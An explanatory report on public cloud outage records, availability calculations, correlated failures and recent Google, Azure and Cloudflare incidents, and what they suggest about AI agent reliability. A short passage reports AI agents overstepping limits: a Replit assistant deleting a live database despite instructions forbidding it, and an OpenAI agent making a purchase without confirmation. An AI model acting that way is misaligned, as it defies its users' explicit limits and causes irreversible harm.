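# What hyperscale cloud incident histories imply about achievable AI reliability

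## What cloud outage records are and what is inferred from them

A hyperscale cloud is a very large computing service that customers rent over the internet instead of buying and running their own machines. The best known are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Tens of thousands of businesses depend on them, so one fault at a provider can stop shops, games and payrolls at the same moment. After the worst failures, the providers publish accounts of what went wrong. These accounts bear on how reliable AI agents can become. AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools, and many companies would like to run them without supervision. Clouds are a useful comparison because they are complicated software that already has to work around the clock, supported by some of the best-funded engineering in the world.

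### How a cloud is laid out

Providers divide a cloud by geography. A zone is one or more data centers built to fail separately from other zones, and a region is a group of nearby zones. AWS runs 123 zones in 39 regions, with at least three in every region, according to its *Regions and Availability Zones*.

AWS's *Availability Zones* describes zones up to 60 miles apart. That is far enough that one fire, flood or power cut should not reach two of them, and close enough that a customer can write the same data to two zones at once with a delay of a few milliseconds. Zones do not share generators or cooling equipment. AWS also updates a region's zones at different times, so a bad update should reach one zone before the next.

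A service that works 99.9% of the time is down 0.1% of the time. If two copies fail independently, both are down together only 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, which gives 99.9999% availability. AWS's design guidance in *Availability* includes this calculation and another showing how dependencies reduce availability. If a service is 99.99% available by itself but cannot work without two others, each also at 99.99%, the three figures multiply to about 99.97%. The calculation for copies holds only if they fail independently, which providers try to ensure with separate power supplies and staggered updates.

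Each service also has two layers. The control plane is the software that configures and directs the service, for example by launching a rented machine or creating a place to store files. The data plane does the service's main work, such as running that machine or reading those files. Launching one machine involves finding a physical computer with room, attaching a network connection, preparing a disk and issuing credentials. Data planes have fewer moving parts by comparison, which AWS says in *Control planes and data planes* makes them statistically less likely to fail. When a control plane fails, machines that are already running can therefore continue to work, but customers cannot start new ones.

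### What a postmortem contains, and which outages get one

Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what staff did to end it, its root causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat. A postmortem of an outage also gives a timeline. Google's engineers write one after any loss of data, for example, or when an on-call engineer has to step in or monitoring misses the problem. They write it "blamelessly", assuming that everyone involved acted sensibly on the information they had, because people who expect punishment hide mistakes.

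Those are internal documents. The public gets a selection, and each provider selects differently.

AWS commits to publishing a "post-event summary" when an issue has broad and significant customer impact and also causes a significant percentage of control plane calls to fail, affects a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure or resources, or involves a total power failure or a significant network failure. AWS puts no number on "significant". Each summary covers the scope of the impact, the contributing factors and the actions taken, and stays online for at least five years. AWS lists 18 summaries from April 2011 to October 2025, a little over one a year.

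The most recent entry on that list, for example, describes a fault in DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, that cut customers and other AWS services off from the DynamoDB database. AWS reports that the disruption began at 11:48 PM on October 19, 2025, that its engineers had identified the source by 12:38 AM, and that an operator had to intervene manually to correct the underlying problem.

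In *After an incident*, Microsoft commits to publishing a preliminary review of its largest incidents, generally within 72 hours of their end, and a final review, generally within 14 days. It sends its reviews to affected customers, but its public history page includes only incidents with the broadest impact, such as those that hit several services and several regions (Microsoft, *Azure status overview*). Google posts incident reports to a public feed, including a recent report on a power failure at a London zone in October (Google Cloud, 2026).

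In *Handling a Regional Outage*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely counted the public reviews for 2023. Google had published more than 100 and Azure 15. AWS had published none until October 20, when it released an account of a June outage five days after Gergely asked for one. The counts mostly measure willingness to publish, so they don't show that Google's cloud was less reliable than Amazon's.

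Other outage records have their own biases. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) combines operators' status pages with complaints that users filed on outage-reporting sites, because operators rarely disclose every failure. One of its examples is an outage at GitHub, the code-hosting service, on July 13, 2020. GitHub's staff were investigating by 4:06 AM UTC and had found the cause by 5:53. Most users were asleep or off work, and their complaints rose only as the morning went on. An estimate based on complaints alone would get both the start and the severity of the outage wrong.

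### Availability and the nines

Availability is the share of time, or of requests, in which a service works. Engineers estimate it from two averages, the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

Availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

In AWS's example, a service runs for 150 days between failures and takes one hour to repair, so its availability is 3,600 hours divided by 3,601, or 99.97%. A service that fails half as often but takes two hours to repair has the same availability, so halving the repair time improves availability as much as halving the failure rate.

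Engineers describe these percentages by their number of nines. Three nines is 99.9% and four nines is 99.99%. Each extra nine cuts the permitted downtime by a factor of ten.

| Availability | Downtime allowed per year | Failures allowed in 2.5 million requests | Running time needed between failures, if each repair takes an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% (two nines) | 5,256 minutes | 25,000 | 4 days |
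| 99.9% (three nines) | 526 minutes | 2,500 | 42 days |
| 99.99% (four nines) | 52.6 minutes | 250 | 14 months |
| 99.999% (five nines) | 5.3 minutes | 25 | 11 years |

AWS suggests 99.9% availability for internal tools such as project tracking, and 99.999% for cash machines. Coyer and Alafriz (2025), in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, put the October 2025 outage at 15 hours. A service that was completely down for that long would have used up 17 years of the downtime allowed by a 99.99% target, though many of the affected services were only partly impaired.

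The table has a column for requests because a service spread across the world is nearly always working for some users, which makes minutes of downtime a poor measure of its reliability. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company therefore counts the share of requests that succeed. For work that nobody is waiting for, such as a nightly job that copies records between databases, it counts the share of records processed correctly. An AI agent's task success rate is the same kind of measure.

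All of these figures describe the past, so an availability figure for next year is a forecast, however exact the record behind it. Manufacturers can test how long a disk lasts, and the disk stays much the same until it wears out. Software does not wear out, but it keeps changing. According to AWS's *Distributed system availability*, Amazon might make 450 to 750 million changes to its software in the three to five years that a disk might last. AWS also warns there that the causes of past failures may never recur and that future causes may be unknowable.

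### Why a service-level agreement is not a measurement

Cloud contracts also contain availability figures, but these are targets, not measured failure rates. A service-level agreement attaches a consequence, usually financial, to missing a target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* classifies a target as only an objective if nothing in particular happens when the provider misses it.

The *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* commits AWS to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep its rented machines available 99.99% of each month for customers who spread them over at least two zones. That allows a little over four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Below 99.99%, customers can claim a credit of 10% of the month's bill for that service in that region, rising to 30% below 99% and 100% below 95%. A seven-hour loss of the whole region in a 30-day month would earn the 10% credit. The credit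 applies to future bills and is not a refund, and AWS gives it only to customers who file a claim in time with logs to prove the outage.

Downtime is also defined narrowly. Under the multi-zone promise, a region counts as unavailable only when all of a customer's machines in two or more zones have no outside connection at the same time. Being unable to launch new machines does not count as downtime if the existing ones stay connected. Outages from causes outside AWS's reasonable control do not count either.

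The contract figure can also understate reliability. Google describes offering business customers 99.9% availability while holding itself to a stricter internal target. The figure is a commercial term and may be higher or lower than what the service achieves.

### Three readings of the record

Even if the record were complete, its implications for AI agents would not be obvious, and there is a good case for each of three rival inferences.

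One inference is that cloud reliability marks a practical ceiling. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage* (2025) describes a core premise of the business as the idea that a central operation full of sharp engineers will run servers better than each customer's own staff could. These operators have money, years of postmortems and engineers on call at every hour, and they still have outages that last most of a day. In 2023 a fire took a Google region in Paris offline for about a day and one of its zones for two weeks. AWS calls eliminating all failures unrealistic, and Google Cloud's *Set realistic targets for reliability* advises customers to aim for something like 99.99% and never for 100%.

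Clouds may stop at four nines by choice. Google treats an availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, since one more step of reliability can cost 100 times as much as the step before. Even so, a defender of the ceiling can argue that there is little reason to expect agents to do better, because whoever runs them will face similar costs and the same pressure to ship new features. Agents also start with disadvantages that clouds don't have. They can behave differently on two runs of the same task, and the agents at issue here lack human fallback, meaning a person able to notice a failure, stop the system and restore or replace its work.

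The opposite inference starts from the fact that disks and cables in the cloud break constantly. Azure's engineers told customers in 2023 that they deal with about 40 cuts to fiber-optic cables a day, most of which no customer notices. On this view, the achievement is that so many hardware failures cause so few outages, and focusing on the occasional outage misses this. The mathematician John von Neumann was working on how to build a dependable whole from undependable parts before the cloud industry existed, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956).

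Some AI researchers now propose building dependable agents from fallible language models, the text-generating systems inside most agents, rather than waiting for a perfect model, much as dependable cloud services are built from unreliable storage disks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job without error only 36.6% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), by Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, proposes having several models do each step and taking the majority answer. With five models that each err 5% of the time, the majority errs about 0.1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the models err independently, as does the one for copies in separate zones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a run of more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks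 between pegs, with no mistakes. The system cut the task into minimal steps, voted on each one and flagged suspect answers, partly to reduce errors that models make together.

Another view is that clouds are a poor comparison altogether, because a cloud service that is down mostly does nothing, while a failing agent may act wrongly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

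The availability formula fits such cases badly. Restarting the agent that deleted the database makes the agent available again, but the database is still gone. A wrong action can also be a silent failure, one that raises no error signal, so there may be no outage to time. A cloud service that rejects a valid request has failed, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts an agent as having behaved reliably if it notices that its reasoning is unsupported and stops or asks a person.

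Cloud engineers make this distinction in their own work. Google gives the example of an application that stores contacts. Engineers would fix an occasional failure to load profile pictures while the service runs, but if the application showed one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down until the problem is understood. A record of minutes lost would count that shutdown as the failure, even though it was the remedy.

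AWS's *Understanding availability* defines reliability as the ability to do the right thing, when requested, within the specified time, so AWS might say that its concept of reliability already covers wrong actions. The published records and contracts, however, mostly concern services that stopped or slowed. The evidence on wrong actions by agents consists largely of stories, and nobody recorded how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Pan and colleagues use such stories only to classify causes and decline to calculate rates from them.

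## How often clouds fail, estimated from public records

Nobody outside the providers has a complete list of cloud failures, so every published failure rate depends on how researchers looked for failures. They have read news reports, collected status pages and user complaints, run automated tests from outside the clouds, and surveyed data center operators. Their estimates differ a lot, and much of the difference comes from the method.

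### Four ways to count outages

The oldest of these datasets comes from *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016), which covers 32 popular internet services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's rented machines. Gunawi and colleagues used a search engine to look for each service's outages month by month from January 2009 to December 2015, reading the first 30 results of every search. The 1,247 news stories and postmortems they collected describe 597 unplanned outages, or about 2.7 per service per year.

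By that count, 25 of the 32 services averaged less than 99.9% availability and two averaged less than 99%. In their worst years, 27 missed 99.9% and ten missed 99%. Gunawi and colleagues treat their figures as minimums, since small outages rarely reach the news and 31% of the outages they found had no reported duration. But their method can overstate downtime, because it counts the full length of an outage in one essential function, such as login, even if the rest of the service kept working. It also makes companies that publicize their own faults look worse than those that don't. The service with the most outages, a social network, averaged 23 a year, mostly because its own press releases mentioned them. The data are a decade old and most of the 32 services are not rented clouds, so these rates are not an estimate for 2026.

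Talluri and colleagues used the Cloud Uptime Archive to compare operators' status pages with users' complaints. Complaints coincided with four of the five failures that GitHub called major, and with two of four at AWS. Many of the minor failures on the status pages had no matching complaints. Failures inferred from complaints were more frequent and shorter than those on the status pages, and some may have been faults in the users' own connections. Operators rated most of their failures as low severity, while the volume of complaints suggested medium severity.

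Operators have a reasonable excuse for some of this, because a status page listing thousands of small faults would tire its readers and make a sound service look broken. The archive's complaints about AWS, Azure and Google stop in December 2020 because Downdetector, the best-known complaint site, blocked the researchers' data collection.

Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud downtime, ran 16.5 billion tests across 500 AWS, Azure and Google data centers in 2025, according to Business Insurance's *Cloud services see decline in downtime in 2025*. That is about one test per data center per second. Parametrix classes an interruption as "critical" if it causes complete or significant disruption of a service (*Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant*, 2026). The company sets that threshold itself, and it benefits when customers worry about outages.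 But its measurements don't depend on providers reporting their own outages, which makes them the most useful of these datasets for hyperscale clouds.

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and advises their owners, surveyed more than 800 operators of data centers of all kinds in 2025, not only hyperscale ones. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) draw on this survey in *Annual outage analysis 2026*. They also keep a tally of outages reported in news and social media, with 122 entries for 2025. They rate the accuracy of such public reports as "poor" and that of their surveys as "fair/good".

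News coverage can greatly overstate the share of outages that are serious. Uptime rates outages from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe), and the top two grades involve financial losses and possibly safety problems. Those grades made up 34% of the 2025 outages in the news tally, compared with 10% in the survey. The tally also includes events that cloud engineers would not count as cloud failures, such as the ransomware attack that stopped the retailer Marks & Spencer's online sales for 46 days.

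| Dataset | How it counts | What it covers | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gunawi and colleagues | News searches and postmortems | 597 outages at 32 services, 2009–2015 | Popular and open companies look worse |
| Talluri and colleagues | Status pages, users' complaints, numbers of players online | Clouds, websites and online games, 2007–2024 with gaps | Operators leave failures out; complaints depend on who is awake |
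| Parametrix | Automated tests | 500 data centers of three providers in 2025 | The company sets the threshold and sells outage insurance |
| Donnellan and colleagues | Surveys, plus a news tally | More than 800 operators; 122 public outages in 2025 | Answers vary with the respondent's job; few are specific to clouds |

### Whether outages are becoming rarer

Data center operators are reporting fewer outages. In Uptime's 2025 survey, half reported an impactful outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. If the risk is the same in each of the three years, an operator's chance of at least one such outage in a given year fell from about 36% to about 21%. The three-year figure dropped 19 points between 2020 and 2023, but only five points in the next two years.

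About one in ten of these outages is still serious or severe, 10% in the 2025 survey and 9% the year before. Uptime asks each operator to grade only its most impactful outage, so an operator with four outages counts once. 73% of the operators graded theirs as negligible or minimal. Combined with the share of operators that had any outage, these figures imply that about one operator in 20 had a serious or severe outage within three years. Because the serious or severe share has held steady while the total has fallen, bad outages are becoming rarer at about the same pace as the others. Donnellan and colleagues add that each one may now do more harm, since more businesses depend on a single site.

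Parametrix's figures for the three big clouds also improved in 2025. Critical downtime fell 28% to 175.3 hours, after rising from 150.9 hours in 2022 to 244.8 in 2024. Business Insurance reports 45 critical events, down from 49.

The drop from 49 to 45 is weak evidence of a real decline, because chance alone would typically move the count by about seven in either direction if the underlying rate had stayed at 47 a year. The fall in hours is bigger, but the total depends heavily on how many very long outages occur in a given year. Parametrix's chief executive said that 2025 had a quiet first half followed by significant outages at all three providers in the second, and that another six months at the later pace would make a record-breaking twelve-month period.

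Talluri and colleagues had the same problem with small counts when they studied Twitter. Users reported 23 failures in the year before the company went private in October 2022 and 13 in the year after, although up to 75% of the staff lost their jobs. The researchers take this as a sign that a large web service can keep running after a huge staff cut. They may be right, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the underlying failure rate had not changed.

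Talluri and colleagues also compare today's websites with systems in an archive from the 2000s. The gap is much larger here, with websites typically going 10 to 100 times longer between failures, but the comparison is even looser because many of the older systems were individual machines rather than services. Websites also fail less often than the clouds they run on, according to the operators' own reports. The researchers infer that the websites add their own protections, such as copies on more than one cloud.

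Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports that availability improved but the worst cases got worse. AWS, Azure and Google all had occasional zone and region outages that year, as usual. Google and Azure also had outages across many regions at once, which probably took down even applications whose owners had paid for a backup in another region.

### Why totals and counts do not describe one customer

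Parametrix's 175.3 hours are the combined length of outages at three companies with 500 data centers between them. That total is 2% of the 8,760 hours in a year, but hardly any customer lost service for that long. A customer who rents machines in Frankfurt may lose nothing when a data center in Virginia fails.

The total still sets upper and lower limits on average availability. If every critical outage had affected just one data center, the average data center would have lost 21 minutes in the year, for an availability of 99.996%. If each outage had affected ten, the average loss would have been three and a half hours, for an availability of 99.96%. The 2% would be right only if every outage had hit all 500 data centers at once. All three figures are calculations that depend on how many data centers a typical outage affects.

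Even an exact figure for each data center would miss some of what customers experience. An outage may disable a database that a particular customer never uses, and a customer may go offline while the provider is working normally. *H1 2026 Cloud and SaaS Reliability Report* (Barua, 2026) describes how Google's systems automatically suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, in May 2026. Railway's customers were offline for about eight hours, including those whose programs were running on AWS.

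Barua runs IncidentHub, a service that tracks providers' status pages, and his report lists 30,246 outages at 1,082 providers in the first half of 2026. AWS had 14, Azure 14, Google Cloud two and Cloudflare, a network that sits between websites and their visitors, 487. He warns against ranking providers by these numbers. Each company chooses which failures to post and how to split them into entries. Cloudflare has hundreds of locations, and a local fault at any of them counts as one outage. A company with a low count may post only its widespread failures, or combine into one entry what another would post as several.

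Durations from status pages are also unreliable. On April 29, 2026, Cloudflare reported a delay in processing some security logs and had a fix in place within 40 minutes. The service kept working throughout, but clearing the log backlog took until May 8, so a program that measures the time between opening and closing an incident would record a nine-day outage.

Raw counts also don't adjust for the amount of infrastructure. North America had just over half of Parametrix's critical downtime events in 2025, which the company calls unsurprising because most cloud infrastructure is there.

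### A few long outages make up most of the downtime

On November 12, 2026 Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Outlook email and Teams, failed around the world because of what Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes as a latent defect in Windows. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, puts the outage at nearly 24 hours, and Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, at just under a day for some customers. Resellers told the trade magazine CRN that it lasted more than 24 hours, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. Take 23 hours and 50 minutes, for a customer who had no service the whole time and no other trouble all year:

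- 23 hours 50 minutes is 1,430 minutes, and a year has 525,600.
- 1,430 ÷ 525,600 = 0.27%, so availability for the year is 99.73%.
- A four-nines target allows 52.56 minutes a year, and 1,430 ÷ 52.56 = 27.2, so the outage used up about 27 years of the allowance.

Suppose that a service has one such outage every ten years and is otherwise perfect. Its downtime averages 143 minutes a year, which gives an availability of 99.973%, but no actual year matches that average. In nine years out of ten the service has no downtime, and in the other it loses almost a full day. A business that prepares for only two or three hours of downtime a year will therefore be unprepared for the outage.

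Short records make this worse. With a one-in-ten chance of an outage each year, a five-year record of this service would contain no outage about 59% of the time, and an engineer would report 100% availability. If the record included one outage, the engineer would report about 99.95% for the same service. Anyone judging an AI agent by its first clean year has the same problem, because a short record without a disaster is weak evidence about rare disasters.

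The worldwide uptime percentages that Microsoft publishes each quarter for Microsoft 365 show the pattern. *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* (Redmond, 2026) lists the most recent ones, and the minutes in the table are calculated from them.

| Quarter | Uptime (measured by Microsoft) | Minutes lost (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–March 2025 | 99.988% | 16 |
| April–June 2025 | 99.995% | 7 |
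| July–September 2025 | 99.991% | 12 |
| October–December 2025 | 99.954% | 61 |
| January–March 2026 | 99.526% | 614 |

The service had more than six times as much downtime in the first quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. The average for the five quarters is about 142 minutes, but no single quarter was close to that. Redmond notes that the 99.526% uptime in the first quarter of 2026 is the lowest since he began keeping records in 2013. Microsoft reported between 99.94% and 99.98% for the four quarters to June 2013, so ordinary quarters have improved a little since then, while the worst quarter has become much worse. These are worldwide figures, and a large incident can leave one customer with many hours of downtime and another with none.

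A few long outages also account for much of the clouds' downtime. Parametrix recorded six outages of more than ten hours each in 2024, totaling nearly 100 hours (*"Critical" cloud service outages up by nearly one fifth in 2024*, 2025). If all six counted as critical, they made up 12% of the year's critical events and about 40% of its critical downtime, and the other 43 events averaged a little over three hours each. The AWS outage of October 2025 was the biggest event Parametrix has ever recorded, though total hours fell that year.

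Gunawi and colleagues found that outage durations varied widely within every kind of cause, so the cause of an outage doesn't predict well how long the repair will take. The median duration ranged from 1.5 to 24 hours depending on the cause, and almost every cause had produced at least one outage longer than 50 hours. Outages from power failures and natural disasters tended to last longest, because these events often disable the backups too.

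In Uptime's news tally, 55% of the outages in 2025 ended within 12 hours. The share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year running. Donnellan and colleagues attribute part of the rise to damaged fiber and undersea cables, which need physical repair, and also mention cyberattacks as a cause of long outages.

Talluri and colleagues found that the longest failures of web and cloud services (measured at the 95th percentile, the length that only one failure in 20 exceeds) are four to ten times shorter than in the older archive. This seems to conflict with Uptime's finding, but both can be true, since Uptime's tally includes cut cables and ransomware and covers only the past few years. The median failure, however, is no shorter than it was 20 years ago, and by the website operators' own reports it is about five times longer. This is discouraging, because two decades of better tools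 do not seem to have shortened the ordinary outage.

A failure's length is also an imperfect guide to its harm. In users' reports, there was a weak tendency for more severe failures to last longer (a correlation of 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the website operators' reports, there was no relationship between severity and length.

### Estimates for one region, several regions and a whole provider

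No public dataset gives the long-run availability of a single service in a single region. Multiplying how often long outages happen by how long they last can give a rough figure, as long as the inputs are stated.

Provider-wide outages are the easiest to count because they make the news. Parametrix describes two in 2025 as global. Google's, on June 12, followed a faulty update to its quota policy, and Azure's, on October 29, followed a configuration change to Front Door, the service that many customers use to route visitors to their websites. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 was a third, though it affected an office suite rather than rented machines. Three providers over nearly two years is about six provider-years, so the observed rate is about one outage every two years for each provider. Because the count is so small, it is statistically compatible with true rates from one every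 ten years to three every two years. Slightly more than half of the outages in Uptime's tally ended within 12 hours, so 12 hours is a reasonable stand-in for the length of a typical provider-wide outage.

We can assume that an outage of one region lasts 15 hours, the length Coyer and Alafriz reported for the AWS outage of October 2025. That outage was in us-east-1, AWS's region in Virginia, which also had a major disruption in 2024, so one long outage every two years is a fair assumption for an unlucky region. For a quiet region, we assume one every ten years, which is a guess.

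A service in a single region is exposed to both regional and provider-wide outages. A service that can run from two regions of the same provider should lose time only to provider-wide outages, if the switch between regions works. The ranges below assume one provider-wide outage every ten years at best and one every two years at worst.

| Case | Estimate | Measured or calculated |
| --- | --- | --- |
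| One region, in a year with a 15-hour outage | 99.83% | Calculated from a reported duration |
| One service in one region, long-run average | 99.85% to 99.97% (about 3 to 14 hours a year) | Calculated |
| Several regions of one provider, long-run average | 99.93% to 99.99% (about 1 to 6 hours a year) | Calculated |
| Provider-wide outages, 2025 to early December 2026 | 3 in about 6 provider-years | Measured (a count of reported events) |
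| Underlying rate of provider-wide outages | One every ten years to three every two years | Calculated from that count |
| Microsoft 365 worldwide, by quarter since 2025 | 99.526% to 99.995% | Measured by Microsoft |

These estimates cover only long outages, and small faults would lower availability a little further. In the first three quarters of 2025, which were quiet, Microsoft 365 lost time at a rate of about 45 minutes a year, or 0.01 percentage points. The estimates also overstate downtime for some customers, because few outages disable everything. The table counts all Azure customers as down in the October outage, although those who did not use Front Door were much less exposed to it. At the highest rate consistent with the count, three provider-wide outages every two years, a multi-region service would average only 99.79% availability.

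Status pages support the same general pattern. Uptime Institute (2025) used the providers' own updates to calculate the 2024 availability of AWS, Azure and Google regions, and found that most regions had high uptime while some had serious incidents. The single-region range will therefore look too pessimistic to most customers in most years, because it averages over lucky and unlucky years. It has the same weakness as the other averages above.

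Some events do not belong in any such range because nobody can estimate their frequency from a few years of postmortems. The 2023 fire that closed a zone in Google's Paris region for two weeks cut that zone's availability for the year to about 96%. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and AWS expected to need several months to return to normal operations. A region that is down for four months is available for 67% of the year.

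A second region would have helped in all of those cases. It could also have helped in October 2025, since the AWS failure stayed entirely within us-east-1, according to Gartner's *Don't Let the AWS Outage Erode Your Trust in the Cloud*. But the benefit is far smaller than it would be if regions failed independently. At the bad end of the single-region range, two independent regions would be down together for about 75 seconds a year, while the bad end of the estimate for several regions is six hours.

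## Why redundant copies fail at the same time

If three copies of a service were each down 0.1% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together one billionth of the time, or about 0.03 seconds a year. No cloud service comes close to that.

The calculation goes wrong because the copies usually run the same program, load the same configuration files and take updates from the same source, so one bad update can disable all of them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components at once. More generally, failures are correlated if they occur together more often than they would if the components were independent.

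### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers worked on this problem long before cloud computing existed. A reactor has several emergency pumps in case one fails, but a design flaw or a maintenance mistake repeated on each pump can disable them all. In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed a simple way to account for such failures, called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a certain share of each copy's failures, beta (β), comes from causes that disable every copy, and that the rest occur independently.

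If Q is the fraction of time that one copy is down, the fraction of time that all n copies are down together is:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

With Q at 0.1%, β at 5% and three copies, shared failures take down all three copies about 0.005% of the time, or 26 minutes a year. Independent failures do so less than a billionth of the time. The combined downtime is about 50,000 times what it would be if the copies failed independently.

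| Copies, each down 0.1% of the time | Yearly downtime if independent | With β = 1% | With β = 5% | With β = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 526 minutes | 526 minutes | 526 minutes | 526 minutes |
| 2 | 32 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 26.8 minutes | 53.0 minutes |
| 3 | 0.03 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 26.3 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| 10 | practically none | 5.3 minutes | 26.3 minutes | 52.6 minutes |

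The factor of 50,000 is so large mainly because the predicted downtime for three copies is tiny if they fail independently. For two copies, the same 5% makes the result only about 50 times worse. The maximum gain from redundancy, 1/β, is a more useful number. With a β of 5%, no number of copies can cut downtime by more than a factor of 20. The second copy achieves nearly all of that reduction. A third saves half a minute a year, whereas halving β would save 13 minutes.

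Engineers can't calculate β from a design alone, so they estimate it from failure records or use rules of thumb, which mostly fall between 1% and 10%. The estimates above for long cloud outages imply a larger share. If a region's own long outages are as frequent as provider-wide ones, the provider-wide ones cause 44% of the region's long-outage downtime, and adding more regions can remove only a little more than half of it. The share falls to 14% if regional outages are five times as frequent as provider-wide ones, and rises to 80% if provider-wide outages are five times as frequent as regional ones. These cloud estimates leave out the small faults that redundancy hides every day, so β for all cloud failures together must be far lower.

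*Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford et al., 2010) measured the effect inside Google's storage clusters, which keep each piece of data on several machines. It defined a burst as a group of machines failing within two minutes of one another. About 37% of machine failures were part of a burst, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Models that treated machine failures as independent typically overestimated availability by a factor of at least 100. The 37% is not a value for β, because most bursts hit only some of the machines, and Google could spread the copies of a file so that one burst was unlikely to reach them all. The beta-factor model ignores shared failures that hit only some of the copies, but later models from the nuclear industry classify shared failures by how many copies they hit.

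### How one change reached every copy

Cloud providers guard against bad updates with staged rollouts, releasing a change to a small part of a system first and widening the release only if nothing breaks. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all had staged rollouts before the outages described here. In most of these cases, the rollout covered only part of the change, and the fault spread worldwide through something else.

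**Google Cloud, June 12, 2025.** Service Control checks whether each request to Google's services is authorized and within the customer's quota. About two weeks before the incident, Google added a new quota check to it. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, Google rolled out the new code region by region without trouble. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. This was a latent defect, a fault in a running system that does nothing until some condition triggers it.

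At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google manages quotas globally, so its database copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use a value that did not exist, and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

The code didn't handle such an error, and Google had released it without a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few internal projects first. With a flag, Google would have caught the problem in staging, according to the copy of the report that Ventrata, a Google customer, posted on its status page.

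**Azure Front Door, October 29, 2025.** Front Door runs on servers at more than 210 sites. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how the service copes with losing a server, a rack, a site or even a region, partly by sending traffic to a second ring of sites. These measures don't protect against a bad configuration, because Microsoft sends each customer's settings to servers across the whole network, and thousands of other customers share those servers.

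A change to a customer's settings goes to test sites and then to increasingly large groups of servers. The system checks error rates and delays at every stage, and a complete rollout used to take five to ten minutes. On October 29, a series of changes made across two versions of the control plane produced data that the servers could not process safely. The servers loaded it and kept serving traffic, so every health check passed. They crashed later, when a background task cleared the old settings and triggered a bug in how the software tracked what was still in use.

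By then the bad data was everywhere. Because the rollout had appeared to succeed, the system had also saved that data as the "last known good" copy it used for automatic rollback. Azure's status page showed critical problems in every region, and The Stack counted at least 20 affected services. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage lasted nearly nine hours.

The same protection had worked earlier in the month, when it blocked bad data from a different bug on October 7. On October 9 engineers cleaned up the leftover data by hand, using a procedure that bypassed the protection, and the data moved past the test sites and crashed some of the servers. That outage reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. It was much smaller than the later one because the data had reached only the next stage of the rollout.

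Microsoft has since made the servers finish processing new settings before the health check, so a fault should show within ten seconds at each stage. It also slowed rollouts to about 45 minutes. A separate process on every server, called Food Taster, loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. For some of its own critical services, Microsoft set up a separate group of servers running a day-old configuration. This targets β most directly, because a change made today cannot break yesterday's settings.

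**Cloudflare, November 18, 2025.** Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 began with a file that its servers use to recognize bots. A database query regenerated the file every five minutes, and each new version went to the entire network because attackers change tactics quickly (Cloudflare, 2025). That morning, engineers changed some database permissions. The query did not specify which set of tables to read, so under the new permissions it began returning duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits of a request that help a model judge whether a person or a bot sent it. The duplicates pushed the list past 200, the limit built into the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed.

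Cloudflare had not vetted the file because it had made the file itself. The company has since promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks input from users. The program had a limit on the file's size but no instructions for what to do when a file exceeded it, such as going back to the previous version.

The engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, which made the outage harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept failing and recovering as good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, went down at the same time by coincidence. Some of the team suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

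Cloudflare was moving customers from one version of its traffic software to another at the time, and both versions failed on the same file. The new version returned error pages. The old one stayed up but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. Having a second implementation did not prevent the failure here, and it made the failure silent for customers on the old version.

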